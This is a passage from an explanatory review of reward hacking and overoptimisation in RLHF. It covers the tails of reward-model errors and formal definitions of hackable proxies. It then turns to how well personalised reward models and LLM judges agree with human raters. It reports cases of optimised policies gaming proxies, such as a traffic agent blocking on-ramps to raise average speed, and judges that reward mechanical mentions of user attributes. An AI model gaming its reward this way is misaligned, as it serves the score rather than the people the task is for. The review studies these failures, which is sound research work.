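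The paper states that the average gold reward in this example tends to zero as the cut-off rises. It should tend to 1, because the best of the mediocre responses need the least luck to pass the cut-off. The paper's conclusion still holds, since quality stays bounded however hard the developer optimises, whereas under independence it would grow without limit.

Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two openly available reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. On 16,000 texts from a chat model, the larger reward model's scores looked roughly normal. Its scores on 30,000 strings of random word fragments were harder to classify but consistent with a light tail. They then searched for high-scoring strings directly. A policy that used the best one 1% of the time would raise the average reward by only about 0.02, with a KL divergence of about 13 nats.

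This is moderately reassuring about those two models. It does not settle the matter for others, and the researchers could search only a minute fraction of possible texts. They also measured the tail of the reward and not that of the error, although a light-tailed reward makes a heavy-tailed error unlikely. (Strictly speaking, no reward over a finite set of texts is heavy-tailed, so the question is whether a heavy-tailed distribution describes the scores well over the range that occurs.)

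If the errors are light-tailed, something else must have caused the decline that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues suggest that error and quality are not independent, and that the responses the proxy overrates most may have features the gold reward penalises. They also say that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavy-tailed errors. Under either explanation, a low KL divergence does not guarantee that a policy is safe.

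### When does a decline count as reward hacking?

A formal definition of reward hacking has to say which scores count as proxies and how bad the result must be. Maximising the negative of the gold reward would make responses worse, but it wouldn't count as reward hacking because that score was never a reasonable measure of quality. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines both conditions relative to a base policy, which for a chatbot is the model before reinforcement learning. A score is a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward on the base policy's behaviour. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy did.

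For example, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes when people drive normally. In a traffic simulator, however, a policy that maximised average speed learned to block the motorway on-ramps with its autonomous cars. Traffic on the motorway flowed freely, while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. Human drivers hardly ever block on-ramps, so the original correlation contained no information about what happens when they are blocked.

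Laidlaw and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations of pandemic control and insulin dosing, in a small grid game, and in RLHF with a large reward model as the gold standard. In every case, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy, but the correlation broke down after unrestrained optimisation. In the RLHF experiment, the base policy had a gold reward of 16.37, and training without a penalty reduced it to a median of 9.16 over five runs. They did not train a policy directly on the gold reward model for comparison, because they found that strong optimisation could hack that model too.

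The definition suits learned reward models because it allows them to be wildly wrong about responses that the base policy almost never writes. It is also more lenient than the definition of overoptimisation. In the worked example, best-of-64 with the harmful proxy counts as reward hacking, but best-of-32 does not, even though best-of-32 has lost two thirds of the gain available at n = 8.

The definition of a proxy requires only a positive correlation with the true reward, which isn't enough to determine how far a developer can safely optimise. Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on the true reward that depends on the strength of the correlation and on chi-squared divergence, a stricter measure of distance than KL. The bound guarantees an improvement in true reward only if the gain in proxy reward outweighs a penalty for that distance.

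A much stricter standard would require that no change of policy raises the expected proxy reward while lowering the expected true reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy that meets this standard unhackable. They prove that, when a policy may assign any probabilities to its actions, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or gives them all the same score.

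Even a proxy that ranks every single response correctly can fail this test. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers:

| Answer | Gold reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 |

A policy that always gives answer B scores 1 on the proxy reward and 2 on the gold reward. A policy that gives A half the time and C the other half scores 1.5 on both. Switching from the first policy to the second raises the proxy reward and lowers the gold reward, even though the proxy ranks all three answers correctly, because it undervalues B relative to A and C. To avoid this error for every mixture of answers, a proxy must get the relative sizes of the gaps between answers right as well as their order.

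A proxy can be hackable under this definition without being hacked in practice, because one bad pair of policies is enough and training might never pass through it. In the example, full optimisation of the proxy leads to always giving answer A, which is also the best policy on gold. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict and that hackability is far from guaranteeing hacking. The definition also counts a policy with low proxy reward and high true reward against the proxy, even if optimisation would never find that policy. However, considering only policies with near-optimal proxy reward does not remove the problem, because the theorem holds for those too.

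Skalse and colleagues prove that when a developer has a fixed, finite list of policies to choose from, a useful unhackable proxy always exists, apart from trivial cases, though it may ignore some distinctions. In their example, a robot may clean any of three equally important rooms. Rewarding it for the attic and the bedroom alone is safe, because no plan can score higher on that proxy while cleaning fewer rooms. Rewarding it only for the attic is unsafe, because cleaning the attic alone would score above cleaning the other two rooms. The result applies to choosing among a few finished chatbots, but not to training a chatbot by continuously adjusting its probabilities. Even for a finite list, the proof doesn't guarantee that a learned reward model will be a suitable proxy.

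### Very capable optimisers

Best-of-n and a short training run can exploit only some of a proxy's errors. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study an agent capable enough to find the policy that exactly maximises the proxy. They consider consequentialist objectives, which reward outcomes regardless of how the agent achieves them. Such an objective could reward an agent for curing a disease that nobody knows how to cure, but it also places no direct limit on the agent's methods.

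Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparing two agents that don't know what the designer wants. The first also knows nothing about the world, so it is useless but mostly harmless. An untrained humanoid robot, for instance, would fall over and lie there. The second understands the world perfectly but pursues an arbitrary goal, so it could rearrange the world in ways that people would hate. A result is catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold set between the values of these two outcomes, which means it can be catastrophic without being the worst possible result.

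Their central claim is that, under certain conditions, virtually any fixed consequentialist objective leads a sufficiently capable agent to catastrophe. To avoid this, the designer would have to supply an impractical amount of information about the true reward, measured in bits of mutual information (how much knowing the proxy reduces uncertainty about the true reward). If the designer chooses which pairs to compare without regard to the labellers' preferences, each comparison supplies at most one bit, so 300,000 comparisons supply at most 300,000 bits. A fixed dataset therefore limits how much information about the true reward any reward model trained on it can convey, however large the network.

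In this model, an agent has to be competent to cause a catastrophe. Marklund and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that maintains an energy grid's software. If it acted at random, it would be unlikely to do much damage, because even getting a code change accepted takes skill. The danger comes from an agent that is extremely good at maximising an imperfect measure of the grid's performance. Marklund and colleagues also prove that the right limit on the agent's capabilities both avoids catastrophe and produces valuable results. This resembles the peak in gold reward that experiments find at moderate optimisation.

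Despite the resemblance, the experiments don't test the theorem. The theorem's model assumes an agent that knows its environment and maximises the proxy exactly, in a world where most outcomes are worth close to nothing and optimising an arbitrary goal is much worse than acting at random. A chatbot trained briefly under a KL penalty is very far from this setting. Marklund and colleagues say their results apply to any objective that current industrial methods produce, including learned reward models, but this claim about objectives doesn't imply that today's policies are capable enough to reach the catastrophic outcomes.

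## How closely do personalised reward models and judges agree with people?

Automated judges agree only weakly with people who compare a personalised response with a generic one. The best correlations are just under 0.4, and reward models trained to predict people's ratings reach about 0.3. But agreement is nearly perfect when the judge has a written list of what the user wants and one of the two responses was written to avoid everything on it. Both results come from studies published in 2026, and the users themselves didn't do the rating in either study.

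The figure of 0.3 comes from *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026), which splits personalisation into three stages. A model first reads a user's past conversations and lists facts about them, called attributes, such as "user is a Java developer". It then picks the attributes that matter for a new prompt, and finally writes a response that uses them. Most earlier work tested these abilities with invented users, simulated conversations or LLM judges. Zhang and colleagues collected human judgements at all three stages.

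### Finding and choosing facts about a user

The real conversations came from WildChat, a public collection of about a million chatbot conversations. WildChat has no user accounts, so the researchers grouped conversations by scrambled IP address, which means one "user" could be several people sharing a connection. They kept English-speaking users with at least three conversations and more than 15 messages, filtered out apparent bots, and selected 47 users for annotation. For comparison, they added 30 synthetic users, ten from each of three published datasets.

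Meta's Llama-3.3-70B extracted the attributes. Three annotators hired through the recruitment platform Prolific read the conversations, and each judged whether the 1,983 attributes made sense. They found problems with 22% more of the attributes from real conversations than of those from synthetic ones.

GPT-5.4 then sorted the 1,225 attributes that annotators had doubted or rejected. It attributed 54% of the problems to overgeneralisation, such as concluding that a user "is learning French" from one translation request. In 20% the visible conversation did not support the claim. In another 16% the extractor had confused the task with the person, for instance by crediting a user with five years of marketing experience because a fictional cover letter mentioned it. Some of the doubtful attributes are probably borderline rather than plainly wrong, since agreement between annotators was modest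 (a kappa of 0.31).

For the second stage, the researchers took 41 prompts from LIMA, a dataset of instructions for training chatbots, and matched each with four of the WildChat users. The same three annotators decided whether each of a user's attributes should influence the response, for a total of 11,919 judgements. Each annotator marked about 20% of the attributes as relevant, while five LLMs given the same task marked between 40% and 60%. According to the annotators' majority vote, more than 60% of the attributes the LLMs selected were irrelevant.

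The LLMs agreed with one another more than the people did. The average kappa was 0.60 between two LLMs, 0.43 between two people and 0.30 between an LLM and a person. A developer who checks one LLM judge against another could therefore conclude that the judgements are reliable when both judges are making the same mistake. A similar pattern appears in *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026). Two LLM judges favoured the same answer for a simulated student in 81% of comparisons, excluding those where either was indifferent, while the study's two authors agreed on 70% of the comparisons they both labelled.

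Part of the gap at this stage may come from the instructions. The researchers told both people and LLMs to answer yes if an attribute would change the response "in ANY way", even in tone or choice of examples. Qwen3-4B, a small model the researchers also tested, marked "The user is a creative individual" as relevant to a question about the difference between a mode and a scale in music, on the grounds that a creative person might appreciate more examples. The instructions allow that answer if taken literally, but the people seem to have applied a stricter, more practical test.

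The annotation screen also showed the models' votes. If the votes influenced the annotators, they probably made their answers more like the models', and the real gap would then be wider than the measured one. Seeing the same votes could also have made the annotators agree more with one another.

### Rating the personalised responses

In the third stage, the five LLMs wrote personalised responses using only the attributes that most annotators had marked as relevant. This made the task easier than it would be in deployment, where a system would have to choose the attributes itself and would probably choose too many.

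The three annotators saw a user's attributes, a prompt and two responses in random order, one personalised and one generic. They rated which response they preferred given each relevant attribute, on a scale from 1 (strong preference for the generic response) through 3 (neutral) to 5 (strong preference for the personalised one). The 80 items had 367 combinations of item and attribute, and each annotator rated all of them, giving 1,101 ratings.

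The annotators judged 54.6% of the personalised responses to be either tied with the generic ones or worse, so personalisation didn't necessarily make most responses worse. The mean rating of 3.18 slightly favours the personalised responses. Responses from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged just above neutral, while those from Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 averaged below it. With 80 items spread over five models, each average covers only about 16 pairs of responses, too few to rank the models with any confidence.

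The same five LLMs also acted as judges. The paper's appendix gives their mean ratings and their Spearman correlations with the average human rating.

| Rater | Mean rating | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 3.18 | – |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 4.02 | 0.38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.43 | 0.36 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.52 | 0.31 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 3.49 | 0.18 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 3.41 | 0.11 |

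The paper's main text describes the proprietary judges, Claude and GPT, as better than the open-weight ones, whose parameters anyone can download. Claude and GPT do have higher correlations than Qwen and Gemma, but Llama, which is also open-weight, has the highest in the table. Its lead over Claude means little, because the sampling error on each correlation would be about 0.05 even if all 367 ratings were independent. They aren't, since several ratings often concern the same pair of responses.

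All five judges rated the personalised responses more highly than people did. Llama ranked responses most like people did, but it overrated the personalised ones the most, by 0.84 points on a five-point scale, so it was the worst at estimating how much personalisation had helped. Correlation does not measure this kind of inflation. A judge that added the same bonus to every personalised response would still pick the best of 16 personalised candidates, but it would too often recommend a personalised response when the generic one was just as good or better.

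Zhang and colleagues then trained reward models to predict the human ratings, starting from three small language models (ModernBERT, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B). In all of these settings, the predictions correlated with human ratings at only around 0.3, roughly the same as the better LLM judges. The annotators' ratings correlated with one another at only 0.33, so 0.3 may not be a poor result.

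There are other reasons not to treat 0.3 as the limit for personalised reward models. The study used small base models and produced only 367 averaged ratings. Gao and colleagues' proxy reward models did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, although their set-up was very different. The reward models in Zhang and colleagues' study also learned to predict an average over three annotators, not the preferences of any particular user. Zhang and colleagues suggest that each user may need a separate model. They did not train a language model against any of these rewards, so their study measures agreement, not the effects of optimisation.

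### Rewarding a response for naming the user's attributes

The judges may give high ratings partly because several of them favour visible personalisation. A response that opens with "Given your interest in machine learning..." looks personalised even if the rest is what anyone would have received. Zhang and colleagues call this mechanical attribute invocation and warn that it can feel robotic, presumptuous or intrusive.

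The measure of bias was the difference between each judge's average rating for responses that explicitly mentioned a relevant attribute, as identified by GPT-5.4, and its average for the rest. Several open-weight judges rated the explicit responses higher. People rated them 0.03 points higher, which is practically no difference, and GPT-5.4 rated them 0.07 points lower. Claude rated them 0.39 points lower, so its ratings also departed from people's, but in the opposite direction from those of the open-weight judges.

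This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the mention. The explicit responses may have differed from the others in length, content or the model that wrote them. A cleaner experiment would add or remove the phrase and leave the rest of the response unchanged. The human average of 0.03 could also hide a split between annotators who liked the mentions and annotators who disliked them. In that case the right reward would depend on the user, and a judge with no preference would be wrong about nearly everyone.

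The models that mentioned attributes more often in their own responses also tended to reward mentions more when judging. Claude, for example, mentioned attributes in only 5% of its responses. The rank correlation was 0.90, with a reported p-value of 0.04. But the sample was only five models, and an exact two-sided test gives a p-value of 0.08, so the evidence is suggestive at best. If the pattern is real, developers should be wary of using a model to judge its own personalised responses, because it would tend to favour responses like its own.

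A policy could exploit this bias by adding references to the user without adapting the substance of its responses, much as it can exploit a preference for length.

### Near-perfect agreement when the judge has a rubric

Two months before Zhang and colleagues' study, *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reported that an LLM judge agreed with people on 97.5% of pairs. The benchmark contains 2,830 questions, each from a different user, about arts and entertainment, lifestyle, or society and culture. Each question has a rubric listing about five aspects that the user wanted the answer to cover.

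The questions and rubrics come from an existing dataset, LaMP-QA. Zhang, Lin and colleagues explain in the *P-GenRM* paper that each question has a detailed narrative of what the user needed, and that LLMs extracted the rubric aspects from these narratives before human annotators checked them. The rubrics are therefore based on the users' own words, but the users did not rate any of the benchmark's answers.

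Gemini-3-Flash wrote two answers of at most 100 words each to every question, and it had the user's past posts both times. The prompt for the "chosen" answer listed the aspects the user expected. The prompt for the "rejected" answer presented the same list as things the user did not expect and the answer should avoid.

In one example, a doctoral student asks, "Bored with PhD - should I tell my supervisor?" The rubric includes communication with the supervisor and the effect on productivity. The chosen answer recommends talking honestly with the supervisor and suggests what to propose. The rejected answer tells the student to move the research towards more exciting topics but doesn't say whether to talk to the supervisor.

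Five annotators scored the answers from 1 to 5, and the researchers had unsatisfactory ones rewritten. On coverage of the rubric, the chosen answers averaged between 4.84 and 4.93 across the three subject areas, and the rejected ones between 1.44 and 1.49. The chosen answers were also better in general quality, by a smaller but consistent margin. They averaged 4.89 to 4.97 for helpfulness, against 4.30 to 4.55 for the rejected ones. Ma and colleagues nevertheless say that the two sets have equally high general quality and differ only in how well they suit the user. But an answer that ignores half of the question, as in the doctoral example, is worse for almost anybody.

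No reward model in the benchmark exceeded 76% accuracy at identifying the chosen answer. Gemini-3-Flash did best, with 72% to 76% depending on the subject area, while the weakest models were close to the 50% expected from guessing. The models saw only the question and the answers, with no information about the user, because most reward models have never been trained to use a profile. The scores therefore measure how often a judgement of general quality matches a person's wishes, and don't show how well a model can personalise when it has information about the user.

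Some of the accuracy above 50% may not require judging the quality of the answers. A simple classifier given only the frequency of common words such as "the" and "of" in each answer could tell chosen from rejected answers up to 65% of the time. Ma and colleagues argue that reward models do not depend on such cues, since the models' accuracy barely changed when another LLM paraphrased all the answers.

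Giving the general reward models the user's past posts made them less accurate. Ma and colleagues also fine-tuned five reward models for personalisation, based on Llama-3.1-8B. These scored between 49% and 68% without a profile and between 52% and 71% with one, so they were no better than good general reward models given no information about the user. The test was somewhat unfair to the personalised models, because several are designed to infer a person's preferences from many earlier comparisons, and the benchmark has only one question per user.

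Gemini-3-Flash's accuracy rose to 98–99% when it received the rubric. The same model had written the answers from that rubric, so this mostly confirms that it could recognise whether it had followed its instructions. A different judge, Qwen2.5-32B, agreed with people 97.5% of the time when it had the rubric. The human annotators also had the rubric, and they scored the chosen answer higher on it in 2,827 of the 2,830 pairs. A judge could therefore match people almost perfectly just by checking which answer covered the rubric's points.

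Even in these easy cases, the judge separated the answers less sharply than people did. On a scale from 0 to 1, people gave the chosen answers an average of 0.97 and the rejected ones 0.12, while the judge gave 0.86 and 0.39. It gave many rejected answers partial credit for aspects that people thought the answers had mostly missed.

### Why the two studies can both be right

Zhang and colleagues asked for a preference between two ordinary responses, neither deliberately written to disappoint the user. The differences were often subtle, no rubric defined what counted as better, and the annotators often disagreed. Ma and colleagues instructed a model to include a list of points in one answer and leave them out of another, then asked which answer covered them. An LLM can be very good at checking answers against a list but poor at predicting which of two reasonable responses someone will prefer.

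The rubric also gives the judge much of the information it needs about what the user wants. Without one, a judge must first infer this from old conversations or a profile, and Zhang and colleagues' models made many errors at this step. LaMP-QA avoids the problem because its users explained their needs at length. If a developer has explanations like these, or can ask users for them, the 97.5% figure is encouraging. It also supports Ma and colleagues' use of the judge to score new answers against known rubrics, but it is little evidence of how well a judge would do if it had to guess the rubric.

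The two figures aren't on the same scale either. Agreement on which of two responses should score higher depends heavily on how different the responses are, and Ma and colleagues made theirs as different as possible in the one respect that mattered. A correlation across ordinary responses also includes those that are hard to tell apart. If Zhang and colleagues had kept only the pairs on which their annotators felt strongly and agreed, their judges would probably have scored better.

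### Comparisons with the users themselves

A person rating a response for a stranger can notice a clumsy reference to the stranger's hobbies, but can't know whether the stranger would find the response useful. Users' own judgements are the better standard, but researchers seldom collect them. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026) reviewed 31 papers on personalisation from ACL 2025, a leading conference on language technology. Eighteen used datasets of synthetic users and 17 used LLM judges, but only two ran studies with real end users.

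Some benchmarks do record users' own choices between responses, but their filtering makes accuracy hard to interpret. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) introduced PersonalRewardBench, which is older than Ma and colleagues' similarly named benchmark. It draws on 131 users of the chatbot comparison site Chatbot Arena and 723 participants in the PRISM research project. It keeps only the pairs on which five LLM judges strongly disagreed, which makes it harder for similar judges than a random sample would be. The PRISM part also leaves out pairs whose ratings differed by less than 10%, which makes it easier. Accuracy on the remaining pairs can be used to rank reward models, but it doesn't show how often they would agree with users on everyday responses.

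Smaller studies have found moderate agreement at best. *Puda* (2026) compared Gemini 2.5 Flash with eight human evaluators on three measures of personalisation and found correlations between 0.45 and 0.53. These are higher than Zhang and colleagues' figures, but they use an average over the evaluators, which tends to raise the correlation by smoothing out individual differences. *Evaluating Podcast Recommendations with Profile-Aware LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) did involve real users. For 17% of the episodes, the LLM judged that the episode suited the user, but the user disagreed. The LLM also identified only 66% of the episodes that users considered strongly mismatched.

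Balepur and colleagues carried out a more detailed study with 21 computer science researchers. Their tool, MyScholarQA, reads papers a researcher has selected, infers a profile, suggests ways to tailor a literature report and then writes it. The participants used it for 90 minutes on their own questions and gave 1,044 judgements. They were satisfied with 73% of what the tool produced. Their complaints included profiles with the wrong terminology for their field, suggestions that would narrow the report too much, and text too vague to be informative. The team's automated tests, which used LLM judges and synthetic users, had missed all nine of the most common types of error.

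Balepur and colleagues then tested whether LLM judges could find these errors when told what to look for. Four judges received the same context as the user, a definition of the error and six examples, and predicted whether the user would be satisfied. For each output that a user disliked, the test included two that the same user liked, so a judge could be right two thirds of the time by always predicting satisfaction. None of the four did significantly better than that. The test was hard because one of the two liked outputs was always the closest in style to the disliked one, and the researchers accept that better prompts or a trained reward model might succeed.

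The largest comparison is *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers invited back 530 people from 52 countries who had rated chatbot responses for the PRISM project two years earlier. Each person talked to four chatbots without knowing which was which, then ranked them. One was a generic Llama model, and another received a description of the user in its prompt. The researchers fine-tuned the third on the pooled PRISM ratings, and the fourth on the same ratings with an added component that learned each person's preferences.

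Users' choices partly support Zhang and colleagues' finding that personalised responses are often no better than generic ones. Shown one response from each chatbot, people chose the generic model's 22.0% of the time and that of the model prompted with a description of them only 17.7% of the time. Much of this difference arose because the prompted model wrote shorter responses, and Kirk and colleagues caution that larger models with better prompts might do well. People most often chose the response from the chatbot fine-tuned for them (31.8%), but they chose the one from the chatbot trained on everyone's ratings almost as often (28.5%), so most of the benefit came from learning what people in general like.

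Kirk and colleagues also had GPT-4o play each participant, using the person's demographic details and their stated values and views on how an AI should behave. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. When GPT-4o read a participant's actual conversations and ranked the four chatbots, its average tau with that person's ranking was 0.22, which means it put about 61% of pairs in the same order as the participant. When it held its own conversations in the participant's place, tau fell to 0.11, or about 56% of pairs. People's own ratings and rankings of the same conversations had a tau of 0.57, so their inconsistency explains only part of GPT-4o's disagreement with them.

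GPT-4o's rankings also depended heavily on the order in which the chatbots were listed. The researchers randomised the order, so the chatbot in each position should have been ranked top about a quarter of the time. People ranked each position top between 23% and 29% of the time. When GPT-4o held the conversations itself, it ranked the first chatbot top in 45% of trials and the last in 7%. Its other biases, including a preference for longer responses, were similar to people's.

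Across all participants, however, the four chatbots' popularity in the simulated rankings correlated at 0.98 or more with their popularity in the human rankings. That correlation is based on only four chatbots, and GPT-4o reversed the top two when it judged the real conversations. Still, averaging over hundreds of simulated people cancelled most of the errors about individuals, so a developer could reasonably use a simulator like this to compare chatbots' overall popularity. A reward for one user's chatbot doesn't benefit from averaging over users, and this simulator would misorder about four in ten of that user's comparisons.

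## How bad is a correlation of 0.3 when people disagree with one another?

A correlation of 0.3 with human ratings is weak, but not as weak as it looks, because the ratings are unreliable. In Zhang and colleagues' study of personalised responses, even a judge that knew exactly what the annotators collectively preferred would have reached only about 0.77. A fourth human annotator would probably have reached about 0.44. Correcting for the unreliable ratings raises 0.3 to about 0.39, which still leaves most of the annotators' shared preference unexplained. The correlation also doesn't show how optimisation would affect the unexplained part.

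### The best correlation a perfect judge could reach

The average Spearman correlation between annotators was 0.325. Classical test theory, which psychologists developed for exams and questionnaires, treats each rating as the sum of a part that all annotators share and a part specific to one annotator on one occasion. Under this theory, a correlation of 0.325 means that the shared part accounts for 32.5% of the variance in one annotator's ratings and the specific part accounts for the other 67.5%.

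Averaging three annotators leaves the shared part alone and divides the variance of the peculiar part by three, to 0.225. The shared part is then 0.325 out of 0.55, or 59%. Statisticians call this fraction the reliability of the average. For n raters whose ratings correlate at r, the Spearman-Brown formula gives

reliability = n·r / (1 + (n − 1)·r)

The reliability, 0.59, is also the expected correlation between the averages of two separate panels of three. A perfect predictor of the consensus adds no noise of its own, so its expected correlation with a panel's average is higher, at √0.59, or 0.77. The expected correlation for a fourth annotator is only √(0.325 × 0.59), or 0.44, because one person's ratings are noisier than an average.

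Dividing an observed correlation by 0.77 estimates what it would have been against a noise-free consensus.

| Compared with the three annotators' average | Correlation | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect predictor (expected) | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| Fourth annotator (expected) | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.38 | 0.49 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.31 | 0.41 |
| Learned reward models | about 0.3 | 0.39 |
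| Gemma-4-31B | 0.11 | 0.14 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variance in one quantity that another accounts for. By that measure, the reward models account for about 15% of the variance in the consensus, and one more annotator would account for about 33%.

The human benchmark has to be someone outside the panel, because each of the three annotators would correlate at about 0.74 with the panel's average when a third of that average is their own rating. The same overlap affects the study's earlier stage, where annotators decided which facts about a user were relevant to a prompt. Zhang and colleagues report that the majority vote had a kappa above 0.7 with each annotator. But each annotator's own vote counted towards that majority, and for three people whose average pairwise kappa is 0.43, this overlap alone would produce a figure of about 0.7.

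### How far to trust the correction

These formulas assume Pearson correlation, which uses the sizes of the ratings and not just their order. They also assume that the raters are interchangeable. Zhang and colleagues reported Spearman correlations for three particular people using a five-point scale, so the corrected figures are approximate.

The approximation seems accurate in a setting with similar levels of disagreement. Uehara (2026), in *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling*, analysed recordings of people speaking English, each scored for fluency by about 80 trained raters. The reliability of a single rating was 0.37. The formula predicted a correlation of 0.60 between one rater and the consensus, and the measured Spearman correlation was 0.62.

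*Rho-Perfect* (Cumlin, 2026) derives a version of the ceiling that allows raters to disagree more about some items than others. In theory, the square of this ceiling should equal the correlation between two independent groups of raters. When Cumlin split the raters of four datasets of speech, films and music into halves, the two values differed by no more than 0.01 in three datasets and 0.04 in the fourth. He recommends at least 50 items with three ratings each. Zhang and colleagues only just meet this standard, with 80 items and three annotators.

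An error in the 0.325 agreement between annotators would not change the corrected figure much. If the true agreement were 0.25 or 0.40, the reward models' corrected correlation would be 0.42 or 0.37 instead of 0.39. The expected score of a fourth annotator would change more, to 0.35 or 0.52.

The 0.3 is much less certain. If all 367 averaged ratings were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about 0.20 to 0.39. If only the 80 pairs of responses were independent, it would be about 0.09 to 0.49, and wider for a reward model tested on only some of those pairs. With the wider intervals, the reward models could be as good as a fourth annotator or close to useless.

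Similar correlations can mean different things under different ceilings. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), an audit of LLM judges, estimates a reliability of only 0.093 for human ratings averaged by occupation. This implies a ceiling of about 0.30, so a correlation of 0.3 would be close to the maximum. In *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026), a model's estimates of how safe streets look correlated at 0.262 with human ratings, but the ceiling was 0.737, so the model missed much of the predictable variation in the ratings. The 0.3 for personalised responses is much closer to the street-safety case.

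Judges can be unreliable too. An LLM judge may give a different score when asked again, and retraining a reward model changes its scores. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) allows for this by multiplying the human and model reliabilities before taking the square root, which lowers the ceiling and raises the corrected correlation. This is reasonable for estimating what a type of model could learn in principle, but it would be a mistake when deciding whether a score is good enough to train on, because the policy is trained on the noisy score.

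### Annotators who rate for strangers

The correction accounts for disagreement among annotators, but not for mistakes they share. Suppose all three of Zhang and colleagues' annotators assume a Java developer wants programming analogies, but the developer is sick of them. Their agreement raises the measured reliability even though their ratings are wrong. Zhang and colleagues say the user should ideally be the judge.

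Nobody knows how large this gap is in their data, and it could matter more than everything the correction covers. Suppose the annotators' consensus correlates at 0.5 with the users' own preferences. A reward model that correlates at 0.39 with the consensus, and has no other connection to the users' preferences, would correlate with those preferences at about 0.2.

But the reward model might also be connected to the users in some other way. The correlation between them could mathematically be anything from −0.60 to 0.99, given that they have correlations of 0.39 and 0.5 with the same third quantity. (The limits are 0.39 × 0.5 plus or minus √((1 − 0.39²)(1 − 0.5²)).) The extremes are very unlikely in practice, but agreement with strangers still puts almost no limit on how well or badly a reward model serves the people it is meant for.

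### Noise, taste and bias

A judge can disagree with a person because the person's rating was partly random, because people want different things, or because the judge systematically rewards something people don't value. The usual correction treats random variation and taste as the same thing. Cumlin counts individual taste as noise, along with the time of day and how recently the rater ate. That is fine for judging the quality of a phone line, but a personalised reward model is supposed to learn individual taste.

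Noise in the ratings mostly wastes effort. If it is only in the test ratings, it makes the reward model look worse than it is but doesn't affect training. Noise in the training ratings gives the model scattered errors. As long as these are unrelated to quality and not too extreme, they cause only regressional Goodhart, the mildest kind.

When users' tastes differ, optimising a pooled score serves an average user, and it can make nearly all responses follow the preference of a modest majority. Suppose 60% of users prefer bullet points and 40% prefer prose. A Bradley-Terry reward model fitted to everyone's choices will score the bulleted version about 0.41 higher. With a KL penalty of β = 0.1, the optimal policy in theory multiplies the odds of bullet points over prose by 58. A policy that initially used bullet points half the time would end up using them 98% of the time, so the 40% who prefer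 prose would hardly ever get it.

How much this matters depends on the population. Dong and colleagues measured how often each person's preferences matched the majority's. The five most active annotators of Reddit summaries agreed with the majority 81% to 87% of the time, so a pooled reward would suit all of them fairly well. Agreement among eight simulated users in the Personal-LLM dataset ranged from 33% to 93%. For the user at 33%, following the majority would have been wrong twice as often as right.

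Bias is the most dangerous of these for optimisation. Random errors raise some scores and lower others, so a policy doesn't learn any consistent habit from them. A bias shifts scores in the same direction every time the favoured feature appears. Suppose a judge adds half a point whenever a response mentions one of the user's attributes, and 5% of responses do so at the start. With β = 0.1 again and no other difference between the responses, optimisation would raise that share to 89%. If users are indifferent to such mentions, this change would not improve the responses.

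A single correlation can't separate noise, taste and bias, or distinguish a harmless proxy from one whose worst errors are concentrated among its highest scores. Other data could make these distinctions.

Repeat ratings by the same person would separate noise from taste. In Zhang and colleagues' data, the part of a rating that other annotators don't share has a variance of 0.675, and nobody knows how much of that is taste and how much is noise. Suppose annotators rated the same pairs again a month later, and their new ratings correlated at 0.7 with their old ones. Taste would then account for 0.375 and noise for 0.30, and a perfect model of one annotator could correlate at 0.84 with that person's ratings, compared with 0.57 for a perfect model of the consensus. If the repeat correlation were only 0.35, taste would account for 0.025 and the perfect personal model would reach 0.59, so personalising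 to an annotator would hardly be worthwhile.

This puts numbers on a point made by Dong and colleagues, who argue that the room for personalisation is the gap between how well a single model for everyone performs and how consistent each individual is. They doubt that people's consistency exceeds 0.9, and note that it may fall when the two outputs are very similar. They could not measure it in the Reddit data, which has no repeated annotations.

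Some older evidence suggests that people are usually more consistent with themselves than with others. In *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016), annotators who labelled the same tweet twice agreed with themselves more than with one another in every dataset except the Spanish one, which had many low-quality annotations. So not all disagreement is random, even about whether a tweet is positive or negative. Some of it may come from annotators reading the instructions differently, which repeat ratings can't distinguish from differences in taste.

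A developer could find the mistakes that annotators share by having the users themselves rate the same pairs of responses and comparing the two sets of ratings.

To look for bias that matters under optimisation, a developer can collect human ratings for the responses that the judge scores highest and check their average. In the simple bell-curve case, if the judge is a harmless proxy with an overall correlation of 0.3, the top tenth of responses by judge score should have an average human rating about 0.53 standard deviations above the overall mean. If the average is well below that, the judge's errors are concentrated among the responses that optimisation favours. The correlation within the top tenth is a poor guide, because it would fall to about 0.13 even for a harmless proxy, simply because the scores are close together.

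### Agreement across prompts and agreement within one

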